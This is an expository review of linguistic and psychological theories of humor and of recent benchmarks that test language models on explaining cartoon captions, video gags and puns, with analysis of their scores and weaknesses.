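# Humor as a test of how well AI models understand shared context and social norms

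## What a listener needs to know to get a joke

Humor covers whatever people find funny, amusing or laughable, from puns and cartoons to teasing and sarcasm. The linguist Salvatore Attardo uses the word in roughly this sense in his handbook entry *Humor*, and adds that everyday labels such as "joke" and "pun" aren't sharply defined. Philosophers have asked since antiquity why people laugh, and linguists and psychologists have developed fairly detailed accounts of how a listener gets from the words of a joke to its point. Computer scientists have recently begun to use jokes to test large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which learn to write from huge amounts of text.

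Jokes test a listener's grasp of shared context and social norms because the listener has to supply what the teller leaves out: the background facts, what the remark really means, and the rule it breaks. Stating these would spoil the joke. A person who laughs at the right moment and for the right reason has therefore shown some knowledge of the world, a decent guess at what the speaker intends, and a sense of what the group will tolerate. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied et al., 2026) similarly claims that what a model picks as funny reflects the cultural references it recognizes and the social boundaries it will cross. Whether this is true depends on how people understand jokes, and on whether a machine would have to understand them the same way.

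*What's behind a P600?*, a study of how the brain processes irony, describes two fishermen who spend a day together and catch nothing. One then tells the other that the day has been really productive. The remark works because of their common ground, meaning what speaker and listener both know or assume, and take each other to know or assume. If the listener thought his friend had slept all day and never looked in the bucket, he would take the remark for a mistake. To rule that out, he needs theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. Psychologists call it first-order when it concerns a belief about the world ("he thinks the bucket is full") and second-order when it concerns a belief about someone else's mind ("he knows that I know it's empty").

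### Two scripts in one text

Many accounts of jokes start from incongruity, a clash between what the setup leads a listener to expect and what the punchline delivers. Raskin (1985) gave the best-known precise version of this idea in *Semantic Theory of Humor*. He used the term "script" for a body of knowledge about a familiar situation, such as what happens on a visit to the doctor and who does what. According to the summary of his hypothesis in Krikmann (2006), *Contemporary Linguistic Theories of Humour*, a text carries a joke if it fits two scripts, wholly or in part, and the scripts are opposite in some way that matters within the joke, such as real and unreal, good and bad, or decent and obscene.

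In Raskin's favorite example, a patient with bronchitis whispers at the doctor's door to ask whether the doctor is at home. The doctor's young and pretty wife whispers back that he isn't, and adds, "Come right in." Whispering fits both a sore throat and a secret affair. The invitation makes no sense in the medical script, so the reader drops that script and finds the one about an affair.

Krikmann is skeptical that dictionary meanings and the rules for combining them can lead a reader to the affair. They bring the reader as far as asking why the wife wants the patient to come in, and the only answer they yield is that she has misunderstood what he came for. Getting to the affair takes encyclopedic knowledge, and the reader finds the right piece of it by intuition and trial and error. Raskin called this knowledge world information but had no good procedure for searching it. Jokes are interesting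 as a test in large part because a machine would have to manage that search somehow.

Raskin also treated joke-telling as a way of talking with its own rules, which he called non-bona-fide communication. In ordinary conversation, people assume that a speaker is being truthful, relevant and suitably informative. Listeners who don't expect a joke first try to interpret the speaker as sincere. They consider that the speaker might be joking, lying or talking nonsense only if that interpretation fails.

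Attardo and Raskin later broke a joke down into six "knowledge resources": wording, narrative form, target, situation, logical mechanism (the faulty reasoning that links the scripts) and script opposition. They ranked these from shallow to deep and predicted that two jokes would seem less alike when they differed in a deeper resource. The psychologist Willibald Ruch tested this on 534 people. The results matched the prediction for wording, form and target, but the three deeper resources did not follow the predicted order. Ruch and his coauthors raised the possibility that the logical mechanism is an artifact of the theory.

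Aharoni makes a more basic complaint in *The two scripts theory*, that most jokes fit the two-script formula only when forced. Raskin himself insists in *The demise of the joke* (2023) that he built the theory for short verbal jokes, and that others stretched it to humor in general. Opposed scripts also can't fully explain why something is funny, since accidentally killing someone you love is deeply incongruous but nobody laughs at it.

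### Violations that seem harmless

That unfunny example comes from *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010), whose theory adds the missing condition. McGraw and Warren hold that people find a situation funny when, and only when, they see it as a benign violation, meaning that it seems to break a norm or expectation and seems harmless at the same time. They list three things that can make a violation seem benign: another norm that permits the act, weak commitment to the norm it breaks, and psychological distance from the violation.

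In one experiment, 66 people on a university campus read short scenarios that each had a tame and an offensive version. One scenario was about a son whose late father had told him to do whatever he wished with his ashes. The son snorts them in the offensive version and buries them in the tame one. Across four scenarios, readers reported laughing in 44 percent of responses to the offensive versions and 5 percent of responses to the tame ones. In a follow-up with 73 people, an assistant watched readers' faces. Among those who could see the act as both wrong and not wrong, 44 percent smiled or laughed, compared with 13 percent of those who saw it only one way.

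Another of their studies is more relevant to norms. Students read about a church that raffles off a Hummer SUV to its members. Churchgoers and non-churchgoers were about equally likely to feel disgust (65 and 69 percent), but 92 percent of the non-churchgoers found the story amusing, compared with 62 percent of the churchgoers. The two groups read the same story but differed in how much they cared about the norm, so nobody could have told from the text alone how funny readers would find it.

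The theory is less precise than these numbers make it look. The scenario that drew the most laughter (62 percent), in which a pork company hires a rabbi as its spokesperson, was also the one the fewest people judged immoral (21 percent). McGraw can reply that the rabbi breaks some other kind of norm. Medical Xpress' *People think immoral behavior is funny* (2010) reports that he extends the theory to puns, which break one rule of language while obeying another. But if every oddity counts as a violation, it is hard to imagine a joke that would refute the theory, and Raskin dismisses benign violation as "very poorly defined." The two camps may be closer than his criticism implies. Veatch points out in *Raskin's theory of verbal humor* that the oppositions on Raskin's own list, such as death and life or obscenity and its absence, nearly all have moral and emotional content.

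### Irony as echo or pretense

A speaker who uses irony says something they openly do not mean. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target. The traditional explanation is that the words stand for their opposite, so "productive" means "unproductive," but this does not explain why anyone would talk that way.

The modern debate grew out of the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) credits him with the idea that most human communication consists of expressing and recognizing intentions. On that view, a listener infers what the speaker means rather than simply decoding it. Grice also proposed maxims that conversation normally follows. *On Grice's theory of conversation* (Wilson and Sperber, 1981) argued that knowing these maxims isn't enough to interpret irony, though one could try to explain irony as a flagrant breach of the maxim of truthfulness.

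Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed instead that the ironist echoes a thought and shows what they think of it. The fisherman echoes the hope that the two men set out with that morning, and mocks it. If irony is an echo, it needs something earlier to echo, whereas a reversal of meaning doesn't. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984), in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*, tested this by giving readers anecdotes with and without such earlier material, and the results favored the echo account. Critics objected that in many examples nobody can identify the source of the echo, but Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, maintained that irony is always echoic. Their notion of an echo includes general expectations about how things ought to go, such as that days should be productive and friends should be helpful. These norms are always available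 to echo when reality falls short, which helps explain why people often use praise to blame but seldom the reverse.

Clark and Gerrig (1984), in *On the pretense theory of irony*, proposed a rival account in which the ironist pretends to be an injudicious person talking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real audience to see through the pretense. Wilson (2006) later defended the echo account in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, Currie (2008) defended pretense in *Écho et feintise*, and Popa-Wyatt (2014) combined the two. On either account, a listener who has worked out that the fisherman doesn't believe his own words still has to identify an attitude and whom or what it is directed at.

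### What the human evidence shows about theory of mind

If that is right, people with a weak theory of mind should struggle with irony, and much of the evidence fits. *Sincere, Deceitful, and Ironic Communicative Acts* reports that children usually start to recognize irony at five or six, and describes research linking their understanding of it to second-order theory of mind. *Mental State Inferences Abilities Contribution to Verbal Irony Comprehension in Older Adults* (Gaudreau, Monetta and colleagues, 2015) compared 30 older people with mild cognitive impairment to 30 healthy ones. The impaired group was worse both at second-order reasoning and at telling ironic from sincere remarks. *A novel task to evaluate irony comprehension and its essential elements* cites a meta-analysis of a dozen imaging studies in which irony engaged the brain's left-side language network together with areas involved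 in theory of mind.

None of this shows that getting a joke always depends on theory of mind. Two abilities can develop or decline together without one depending on the other, and a brain area can be active without being necessary. *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children* describes two studies, by Zajaczkowska and Abbot-Smith, in which cognitive flexibility predicted how well children understood complex irony and theory of mind did not. Researchers also disagree about when children come to understand irony. *Understanding of ironic and literal utterances in 4–9-year-old typically developing children* cites signs of understanding at three or four, along with claims that some thirteen-year-olds still miss some of it.

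Jokes also differ in how much they require a listener to think about other people's minds. Chan and Lavallee (2015), in *Temporo-parietal and fronto-parietal lobe contributions to theory of mind and executive control*, scanned people reading three types of joke and linked brain areas associated with theory of mind to jokes that require the reader to infer a missing step. *A Theory of Mind investigation into the appreciation of visual jokes*, a study of schizophrenia, used 31 cartoons that make sense only to a viewer who sees that a character is ignorant, mistaken or deceived, and 32 slapstick or behavioral cartoons that anyone can follow without thinking about minds. A language model's success with slapstick or a simple pun would therefore be weak evidence that it can reason about people.

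### A weasel asks for votes

One *New Yorker* caption-contest cartoon requires a listener to combine these pieces of knowledge. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) includes it in HumorBench, a test of joke explanation. A man in a suit, with an American flag pin on his lapel, is giving a speech from a podium in the woods, with his aides behind him. A deer, a snake, a frog and some birds watch from the trees and grass. The caption reads, "As a weasel, I need your vote."

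To get this joke, a reader has to recognize a campaign speech from the podium, the pin and the aides. The reader also has to know that candidates like to open with "as a father" or "as a farmer" to show voters that they are one of them. "Weasel" is the name of a small woodland predator and a stock insult for a slippery person, especially a politician, so the candidate is claiming kinship with the animals and also confessing to being a crook. In Raskin's terms, the scripts are the appeal for trust and the admission that he deserves none.

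The reader also has to track who knows what. The candidate assumes that forest animals will warm to one of their own, and he doesn't seem to notice the insult. The caption's writer does, and expects the reader to notice it too, so the reader has to distinguish the candidate's intention from the writer's. This very nearly fits Clark and Gerrig's definition of irony, with the candidate as the injudicious speaker, an uninitiated audience in the bushes, and a reader who understands the irony.

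The norm is that candidates shouldn't deceive voters. The man in the drawing is plainly human, so his claim to be a weasel is a lie told to win an election, and telling it makes him a weasel in the sense of a deceitful person. Readers can enjoy this because the candidate is nobody in particular, the voters are frogs, and most of the magazine's readers accept the custom of mocking politicians. They would be somewhat less at ease if the drawing had a real official's name under it or were shown at his campaign party.

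HumorBench requires an explanation of this cartoon to cover only two points, the insult and the pun. A model could get full marks without explaining the candidate's misjudgment, the lie or why nobody minds.

### Recognizing, explaining, judging and writing

People often say that a model "understands humor" when they have tested one of four different abilities.

Recognizing a joke means noticing that someone intends to be funny. This is the easiest of the abilities to manage from word patterns alone, because jokes have familiar openings and rhythms, and a cartoon caption's format marks it as a joke. Deadpan irony is harder to recognize because the only sign of it may be the situation, not the wording. Recognizing a joke also doesn't guarantee getting it. Bell, in *Triggers of Failure Specific to Humor*, describes hearers who can tell that a remark is meant as humor and understand its language,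 but still don't get it.

A model asked to explain an old joke may have already read the explanation. To explain a new one, it has to find the connecting facts, which takes knowledge and some reasoning but, as the weasel example shows, doesn't always require an account of the norm. People can also understand more than they can explain. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony* reports that children who correctly judged a speaker to be dissatisfied and critical sometimes gave explanations that contradicted their judgments, or no relevant explanation. The researchers note that some children may have given no explanation because such things are hard to put into words. Language models are likely to explain jokes better than they understand them, because they are best at fluent explanation.

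Judging how funny a joke is to a given audience draws on norms most directly, because the same text can be funny to one audience and not to another, as the church raffle shows. McGraw says comedies do poorly abroad for the same reason, since the ways a violation can be benign differ between cultures. A model could still judge some jokes correctly from a record of what a group has laughed at before, without understanding why the group laughed.

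Writing a joke ranges from mechanical to very hard. Attardo and Raskin built variants of the light-bulb joke by changing one ingredient at a time, and anyone can fill in such a template without any social sense. To write something new that a particular group will enjoy and not resent, the writer has to predict how that group will react, which requires understanding its norms as well as everything else the joke depends on.

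### The argument for humor as a stress test

The case for using humor to probe a model's grasp of people runs roughly as follows:

1. A joke leaves unsaid some background knowledge, the speaker's intention and the norm that it bends.
2. A listener who meets a joke for the first time can get it only by supplying all of these.
3. So a model that gets new jokes must be able to supply them, and a model that fails must lack at least one.
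4. Therefore a model's record with jokes shows how well it grasps common ground, other people's intentions and social norms.

To get most jokes, a listener needs to understand the shared context and social norms, but even people sometimes use shortcuts. *Pragmatics as Metacognitive Control* discusses two studies in which autistic participants correctly told ironic remarks from literal ones, though many researchers would have expected them to fail. The participants had only two answers to choose from, and the ironic remarks clashed with the context and were spoken in a distinctive tone of voice. They could therefore answer correctly by rejecting the literal reading, without working out what the speaker intended. *No one-to-one mapping between typologies of pragmatic relations and models* makes the more general point that spotting sarcasm in principle requires recognizing that the speaker knows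 that you know they don't mean it, but in practice hearers may get by on shallower processing.

A language model has more shortcuts to getting a joke than any person. Its training data may include the joke, and certainly includes sentences containing both "politician" and "weasel". Narad and colleagues found that models whose extra training in reasoning covered only math, science and code got better at explaining cartoons, which suggests that part of the task is puzzle-solving. But those models had already been trained on a vast amount of text about people, and practice at reasoning may have helped them use it. A high score alone doesn't show whether a model relied on memory, word associations, puzzle-solving or knowledge of people.

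A failure to get a joke is just as hard to interpret. Models take in text as tokens, chunks that are often whole words or parts of words, and have no direct access to sound. A model that receives "lettuce" as one or two tokens may miss a pun on "let us" even if it understands people well. When Fettach and colleagues asked five models to pick the funniest of ten cards, one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, strongly favored whichever card came third. Not knowing a reference can also be mistaken for a lack of social insight. Raskin, who spent four decades on the theory of jokes, admits that he normally doesn't get internet memes because he hasn't seen the pictures they allude to. That is little reason to think he can't read other people's intentions.

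## Tests that ask models to explain jokes

Each week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to submit captions. Editors pick three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) uses 14 years of these contests to test AI models on three tasks.

In the matching task, a model gets a cartoon and five finalist captions and has to pick the one that belongs to the cartoon. One cartoon shows absurdly large mugs, and its caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" To match them, a model has to notice the mugs and work out that filling them would take a cow's worth of milk. In the ranking task, the model gets a finalist and a less successful entry for the same cartoon and has to pick the finalist. Later studies have used this task to compare models' taste with people's. In the explanation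 task, the model has to explain why the caption is funny. Three crowd workers then choose between its explanation and one by an author of the paper.

Some models worked from the image, and others from a written description of it. These are the percentages of correct answers on the first two tasks, including those of GPT-4, which Hessel and colleagues added in 2023:

| | Matching | Ranking (crowd's favorites) | Ranking (editors' finalists) |
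|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Language model with the captions only | 19.4 | 59.4 | 64.5 |
| Best image model on matching | 62.3 | 57.0 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 with a description and five solved examples | 84.5 | 73.3 | 68.2 |
| Three people with the cartoon | 94.0 | 83.7 | 64.6 |

The matching scores are the better evidence of understanding, because a model given only the captions did no better than chance. At picking the editors' finalists, the same model tied with people who could see the cartoon. The wording of a caption must therefore carry some clue to what editors like, so a good score on that task doesn't require getting the joke.

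On the explanation task, the crowd workers preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 68 percent of comparisons, and to that of GPT-3, an earlier model, in 88 percent. When all three workers preferred the human explanation, GPT-4 had usually misinterpreted the scene. In one cartoon, two cave people in a hole look across at a man in a cave, and the caption reads, "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4's explanation identified the hole as the modern architecture. The comparison somewhat favored the human, because the author who wrote the explanations left out any joke they hadn't understood.

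The written descriptions helped models by noting what was unusual about the scene and linking to relevant Wikipedia articles. Researchers still use this format. A prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) describes a man handing a woman a hot dog outside a pyramid with a vendor on top, and adds that the top of a pyramid is an odd place for a vendor. This note supplies the visual half of the incongruity, but understanding the caption "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?" still requires knowing the biblical story of the Israelites in Egypt. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) uses the same matching and ranking tasks but shows the model the cartoon itself, which is a stricter test.

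### Grading explanations point by point

Crowd workers may prefer an explanation for its style. In five of the eight cases where all three workers chose GPT-4's explanation over the human one, both explanations made the same point. HumorBench, the test that includes the weasel cartoon, avoids this problem by checking each explanation for specific content. Narad and colleagues wrote neutral descriptions of about 300 cartoons from the *New Yorker* contest and the cartoon library Cartoonstock. For each cartoon, they listed one to three "elements," short factual points that any correct explanation must include. The model being tested gets the description and caption and explains the joke in up to 200 words. GPT-4o then judges whether the explanation covers each element.

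They started with 655 elements. To find the vague ones, they had the judge grade the same explanation ten times, then reworded or dropped the elements whose grades kept changing, which left 499. This made the scores more consistent, but it may also have removed some of the subtler points, since a remark about someone's attitude is harder to grade than a pun.

The judge agreed with human experts on 92 percent of 300 test verdicts. It passed about 15 percent of the elements that the experts had failed, and failed about 6.5 percent of those they had passed. Narad and colleagues conclude that the judge is lenient and that HumorBench scores are therefore upper bounds. The second conclusion doesn't follow for the best models, because the judge can only wrongly pass elements that a model missed, and a good model misses few. If a model really covers a share *p* of the elements, a judge with these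 error rates will give it a score of about 0.935*p* + 0.148(1 − *p*). This score is too high when *p* is below about 0.69 and too low when *p* is above that.

OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 87.5 percent. If the judge's error rates held for o3, its true score would be about 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 scored around 80 percent. Narad and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

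They also grouped the 100 elements that models had missed most often into a hard subset, on which no model scored above 60 percent. Choosing elements that the models had already missed partly guarantees low scores. The judge's leniency does matter when scores are this low, since the weakest model's 27 percent would correspond to a true score of about 15 percent.

The examples from the hard subset are more informative than the scores. In one cartoon, a bald man sits contentedly on a giant egg while a woman says to her friend, "I don't know how to tell him it's not his." Explanations had to state that the man should know the egg isn't his because humans don't lay eggs, and only 27 percent did. Every model tested surely knew that humans don't lay eggs. Many people would also leave this out of an explanation because it is so obvious, so some of these failures probably don't reflect a lack of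 understanding.

Other failures look more serious. In one cartoon, a distressed elf sits at a laptop between two colleagues and says, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." No model explained that Santa is a boss making an inappropriate advance to an employee. In another, a woman in her underwear sits up in bed beside a snow globe with a snowman in it and says, "I think the Manhattan skyline is getting suspicious." Only 17 percent of the explanations made clear that she is cheating on one snow globe with another. Both jokes depend on norms about sex and loyalty. The models may have missed the point or avoided stating it. Avoidance is unlikely to be a general problem, though, because shocking or toxic material made up 27 percent of the hard subset and 26 percent of the whole set. Cultural references weren't overrepresented in the hard subset either.

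Narad and colleagues' leaderboard is dated July 2025, so the 60 percent ceiling applies to models that are now well over a year old.

### Missing facts and missing connections

A model can fail to explain a joke because it lacks a fact, or because it has the fact and doesn't see that it matters. Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, tried to find out how much depends on the kind of joke. They collected 600 jokes, 150 of each of four kinds:

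- puns on one word with two meanings, such as "croaked"
- puns on words that sound alike, such as "dyed" and "died"
- Reddit jokes that need only common knowledge, such as one that defines a church as a book club stuck on the same book for years
- Reddit jokes about people and events, such as the advice to anyone attending Stan Lee's funeral to stay after the ceremony, which alludes to the extra scenes after the credits of Marvel films

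Eight models explained every joke. One of the researchers graded all 4,800 explanations for accuracy and completeness on scales from 0 to 5, and counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two students regraded 320 of them and agreed with the researcher about 80 percent of the time on whether an explanation was good.

The models did best on puns with a double meaning. They had more trouble with puns on sound, often claiming that two words sounded alike when they didn't. Reddit jokes were harder still, but the need for topical knowledge seems to have made little difference on average. Loakman and colleagues' regression implies that the odds of a good explanation were about 40 percent lower for an ordinary Reddit joke than for a pun on sound, and 44 percent lower for a topical one. Model size mattered far more. The larger version of a model had about five and a half times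 the smaller one's odds of explaining a joke well, and the gap was most noticeable on topical jokes.

One of these jokes is about the "Tide Pod Challenge" of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The joke is that the brand could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because it had found a new market in teenage snacks. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all identified the craze, but the smaller versions did not. GPT-4o Mini's explanation was that teenagers are messy eaters, so their families buy more detergent.

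The jokes date from 2008 to 2019, and the models' training data ran to at least 2023, so the data for all of them probably included the Tide Pod Challenge. Loakman and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room to store facts that come up rarely. But a small model might also have stored the fact and failed to connect it with snacks. Asking it directly what the Tide Pod Challenge was would help show whether it lacked the fact or missed the connection.

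A better way to separate the two is to give the model the missing fact and see whether it then gets the joke. *v-Hub* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 374 funny video clips that require background knowledge, asking models to pick the right caption out of five. When Qwen2.5-Omni, a small open model, got the background knowledge in writing, its accuracy rose from 61.5 to 66.3 percent. Two other small models improved from 42 to 45 percent and from 25 to 32 percent. The facts may not account for all of these gains, because a note about a clip also indicates which part of it matters. Most of the errors remained, so a missing fact was rarely the only problem for these models.

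### Comedy without words

The full v-HUB collection has 1,218 clips with little or no speech, averaging 14 seconds. Of these, 267 come from Charlie Chaplin's silent films and the rest from the internet. In one clip, rescuers fly a cow beneath a helicopter, and the text on the screen reads "milkshakes." Shi and colleagues gave models either the clip or a written description of it. The people who wrote the descriptions had to include every detail needed to get the joke, without interpreting it.

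GPT-4o picked the right caption for 76 percent of the descriptions and 65 percent of the silent clips. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 62 percent on the descriptions and 58 percent on the clips. A model could get some answers right by choosing the most playful caption, because the right caption was imaginative and the four wrong ones were plain descriptions of other clips. The matching task of Hessel and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because its wrong answers are good jokes too.

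The models' scores fell more when they had to explain the humor. GPT-4o dropped from 0.37 to 0.21 on an automatic measure of how well the events in an explanation match those in the human version. Such measures can mislead, though. Hessel and colleagues found that GPT-3 slightly outscored GPT-4 on word overlap with human explanations, although people preferred GPT-4's explanations in 93 percent of comparisons. On v-HUB, a human rater also scored a sample of 50 explanations. In those ratings, GPT-4o fell only from 0.65 to 0.58, but the open model Qwen2.5-VL fell from 0.69 to 0.42.

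These losses suggest that models depend on someone else to notice the important detail. In one clip, a battery on a supermarket conveyor belt keeps rolling backward and never reaches the cashier. Anyone who describes the clip that way has already found the joke, while a model given the raw video has to pick out the battery from everything else in the shop. Sound helped some of the smaller models, but not Gemini.

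In a further comparison, all four models were worse at matching captions to Chaplin's clips than to recent clips. Shi and colleagues attribute this to historical distance. The models may also have done worse because silent films look different from most of their training videos. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and current ones may well do better.

### Shared context, or reasoning and recall?

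The high scores on written jokes may mean that models now share much of the context that people rely on, or that explaining a joke mostly takes general reasoning and recall. Narad and colleagues lean toward reasoning, partly because the models that did well on HumorBench also did well on other hard tests. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation between HumorBench and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.74. The correlation with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, was 0.65, and it rose to 0.94 without OpenAI's o-series models, whose reported scores came from versions tuned for that test.

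The 0.94 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the p-value reported with it implies a sample of six models. With so few models, this correlation means that the two rankings differ by one swap of adjacent models. Newer and larger models also tend to be better at nearly everything, so HumorBench scores would probably also correlate with scores on an unrelated test, such as a history exam.

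Some models improved at explaining cartoons after extra training only in math, science or code. DeepSeek built R1-Zero by training its V3 model further on math and science problems, and R1-Zero was clearly better than V3 at explaining cartoons. It came close to R1, whose training also covered other subjects such as reading comprehension. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, whose extra training covered only math and code, also beat its base model.

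The grading makes this comparison less reliable. R1-Zero and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus include their reasoning in the final answer, and the judge saw up to 1,000 tokens of it, several times the 200 words the prompt asked for. The judge was also told not to penalize extra material. A model might therefore pass because it mentioned the right interpretation in its reasoning, even if it settled on a wrong one.

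This could also help explain why Loakman and colleagues got a different result. They tested two "distilled" versions of R1, smaller Llama models trained on R1's output, and found no advantage over ordinary models. The 8-billion-parameter version did worst of the eight models tested. They suspect that its reasoning led to errors, which their accuracy scale penalized. But grading is only one possible reason for the different result. The smaller models may simply be worse than R1, and the two studies used different kinds of jokes.

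Models probably rely less on recalling whole explanations than one might fear. Many of the contest cartoons are old and public, and Loakman and colleagues think the models had already seen most of the jokes they tested. But when they searched for explanations of a sample of these jokes, they rarely found any. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's HumorBench score also rose from 80.4 to 83.6 percent when it could reason before answering, which is hard to explain if models were mostly reciting. However, that gain is only about 16 elements, and a larger allowance for reasoning made the score worse.

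The two interpretations are factually compatible. Raskin had no good procedure for finding the one piece of world knowledge needed to understand a punchline, and large models now find it most of the time, at least when given a description of the scene. This requires both a large stock of human knowledge and some skill at searching it.

But common ground also includes what each person thinks the other knows, and these tests barely measure that, as the scoring of the weasel cartoon shows. The high scores are therefore strong evidence that models have background knowledge, but weaker evidence that they understand intentions. They are weakest as evidence that models understand norms, because a model can often leave norms out of its explanation and still pass.

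### What a written joke leaves out

Unlike most humor, a cartoon caption has an anonymous author and a reader who has never met them. Friends tease each other about things that happened last year, but the same remark from a stranger would be an insult. A cartoon's description and caption don't include any history between speaker and listener, tone of voice, or reactions to the joke.

In *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research*, Arnett, Nguyen and Jiang (2026) propose recording humor as an exchange between people. Each entry would have five parts: the context, the attempt at humor, the listener's reaction, an explanation of that reaction, and what the speaker does to recover if the joke fails, such as apologizing, clarifying or changing the subject. This would let researchers test whether a model can tell why a joke went wrong, which they can't do with a collection of prizewinning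 captions.

So far they have mostly worked on the explanations. They took transcripts of TED talks and sitcoms with the audience's laughter marked, and had GPT-4o mini explain why people laughed. They checked 31 explanations by hand and found 14 unacceptable. Seven failed because the transcript lacked earlier context, and five because the joke depended on something the audience could see. The other two didn't explain a reference, such as why a company would call its 24-hour projects "FedEx days."

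In one talk, the speaker asks the audience to shout out answers quickly. He says "black," then "red," and everyone laughs. The audience was presumably laughing at something on the screen behind him, which nobody could work out from the words alone. The model tended to invent an explanation anyway. Cartoon tests don't catch this fault because every item contains a joke and enough information to explain it, so a model never needs to say that it can't explain one.

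Arnett and colleagues then told the model to check first whether the text was sufficient, and the number of acceptable answers rose from 17 to 27. They wrote the new instructions after studying the failures on those same 31 examples, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The improvement still suggests that the model could often recognize missing context when told to look for it.

Recorded laughter is an imperfect guide too. In one transcript, the laughter mark follows a garbled phrase about a money transfer, but the audience had laughed at an earlier remark that *New York Times* readers are generous "in tiny amounts." The proposed format also reduces the reaction to a yes or no. If an audience laughed at a church raffling off a Hummer but the churchgoers in the room stayed silent, the reaction would still count as a "yes."

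## Experiments that change the joke or the situation

The cartoon tests can't detect a model that finds a joke in everything. One way to detect it is to spoil a joke and ask again. Researchers do this with minimal pairs, two items that differ in one small respect, so they can trace a change in the answer to that difference. Suppose the candidate in the woods had said, "As a plumber, I need your vote." The podium, the flag pin and the frogs would still be there, but the insult and the claim of kinship would be gone. A model that understood the original caption should not explain the new one as a confession.

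If a model gives the same answer for the original joke and the altered version, it has probably relied on something they share, such as the topic, the sentence pattern or a memory of the original. This inference holds only if the change ruins the joke for people and doesn't make the item harder in some unrelated way. Most arguments about these experiments concern those two conditions.

### Puns in familiar templates

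Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) applied this logic to puns in *Pun Unintended*. By their definition, a pun needs two meanings, and the rest of the sentence has to support both. In "I bought a boat because it was for sail," "sail" fits the boat and its homophone "sale" fits the buying. They asked seven models whether a text contained a pun: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Mistral 3, DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model distilled from R1.

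They first showed that a model could do well on the standard collection of puns without understanding any of them. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model that they trained on part of the collection, scored 92.5 out of 100 on the rest, while GPT-4o's best score was 93.0. (The score, F1, penalizes both missed puns and false alarms.) They then gathered 128 other puns and rewrote each as a non-pun. "What did the buffalo say to his son? Bison" became "What did the buffalo ask his son? I do not know." RoBERTa's score fell to 64, slightly less than the 67 it would have scored by calling everything a pun. GPT-4o still scored 87, so it must have been using something better than the clues RoBERTa used.

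Some of those clues were stock phrases. In the standard collection, 173 test items used one of six common templates, and 171 of them were puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo therefore built PunnyPattern, a set of 600 puns and 600 non-puns that all use these templates. One pun is "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke." In the matching non-pun, the comedian's life "became chaotic."

R1 recognized 98 percent of the puns in PunnyPattern, but judging from its accuracy, it also labeled about 45 percent of the non-puns as puns, up from about 23 percent in the standard collection. GPT-4o's false alarm rate rose from about 2 to 25 percent. The most misleading templates were "Old ... never die, they just ...", "I used to ... but ..." and "Doctor, doctor." Sentences beginning with "When the" were less misleading, presumably because people also use those words when they aren't joking.

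Guessing from the template is reasonable, since people rarely write "Old bankers never die" except to set up a pun. The models had learned when to expect a joke, but they were much worse at checking whether the text contained one.

### Spoiling a single word

For a second set, PunBreak, Zangari and Marcuzzo took 200 puns and replaced the word that carries the double meaning in four different ways. One of the puns is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon," in which "dragon" belongs in a fairy tale and sounds like "drag on." The table shows how its ending changed, and the percentage of correct answers that two of the models gave on all items of each type:

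| Ending | Type of item | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dragon" | Original pun | 92.8 | 99.8 |
| "prolong" | Synonym of the implied "drag on" | 58.7 | 35.3 |
| "tick" | Random word | 57.5 | 41.8 |
| "wyvern" | Synonym of "dragon" | 37.3 | 25.5 |
| "brag gone" | Nonsense that sounds similar | 32.5 | 10.5 |
| (none) | Random sentence that was never a pun | 99.0 | 84.7 |

GPT-4o did best overall, but it judged only 33 to 59 percent of the spoiled puns correctly, depending on the type of change. All seven models rejected about 80 percent or more of ordinary non-puns.

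The "prolong" type is the strongest evidence against the models, because it roughly keeps the original's literal meaning but has no second one. GPT-4o still called 41 percent of these sentences puns. The sound-alikes are more debatable, since a person might well read "brag gone" as a garbled pun.

Zangari and Marcuzzo give no human scores for the spoiled puns, so we don't know how often people would call them puns. They did hire five native English speakers to judge a sample of the models' explanations, and several marked a few of the spoiled sentences as possible puns. The researchers had added questions about these accidental puns but dropped them because the answers were too inconsistent. The models fell far short of the answer key, but without human scores we can't tell how far they fell short of people.

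The five judges reviewed 80 wrong answers from each of three models, in which the model had identified a pun in a spoiled sentence. Of GPT-4o's 80 answers, 66 relied on a meaning that the context didn't support, and 50 paired two words that neither looked nor sounded alike. Only nine gave a word a meaning it doesn't have. R1 made fewer mistakes, but unsupported meanings were its most common problem too. The models' definitions were mostly correct, but they often didn't fit the sentence.

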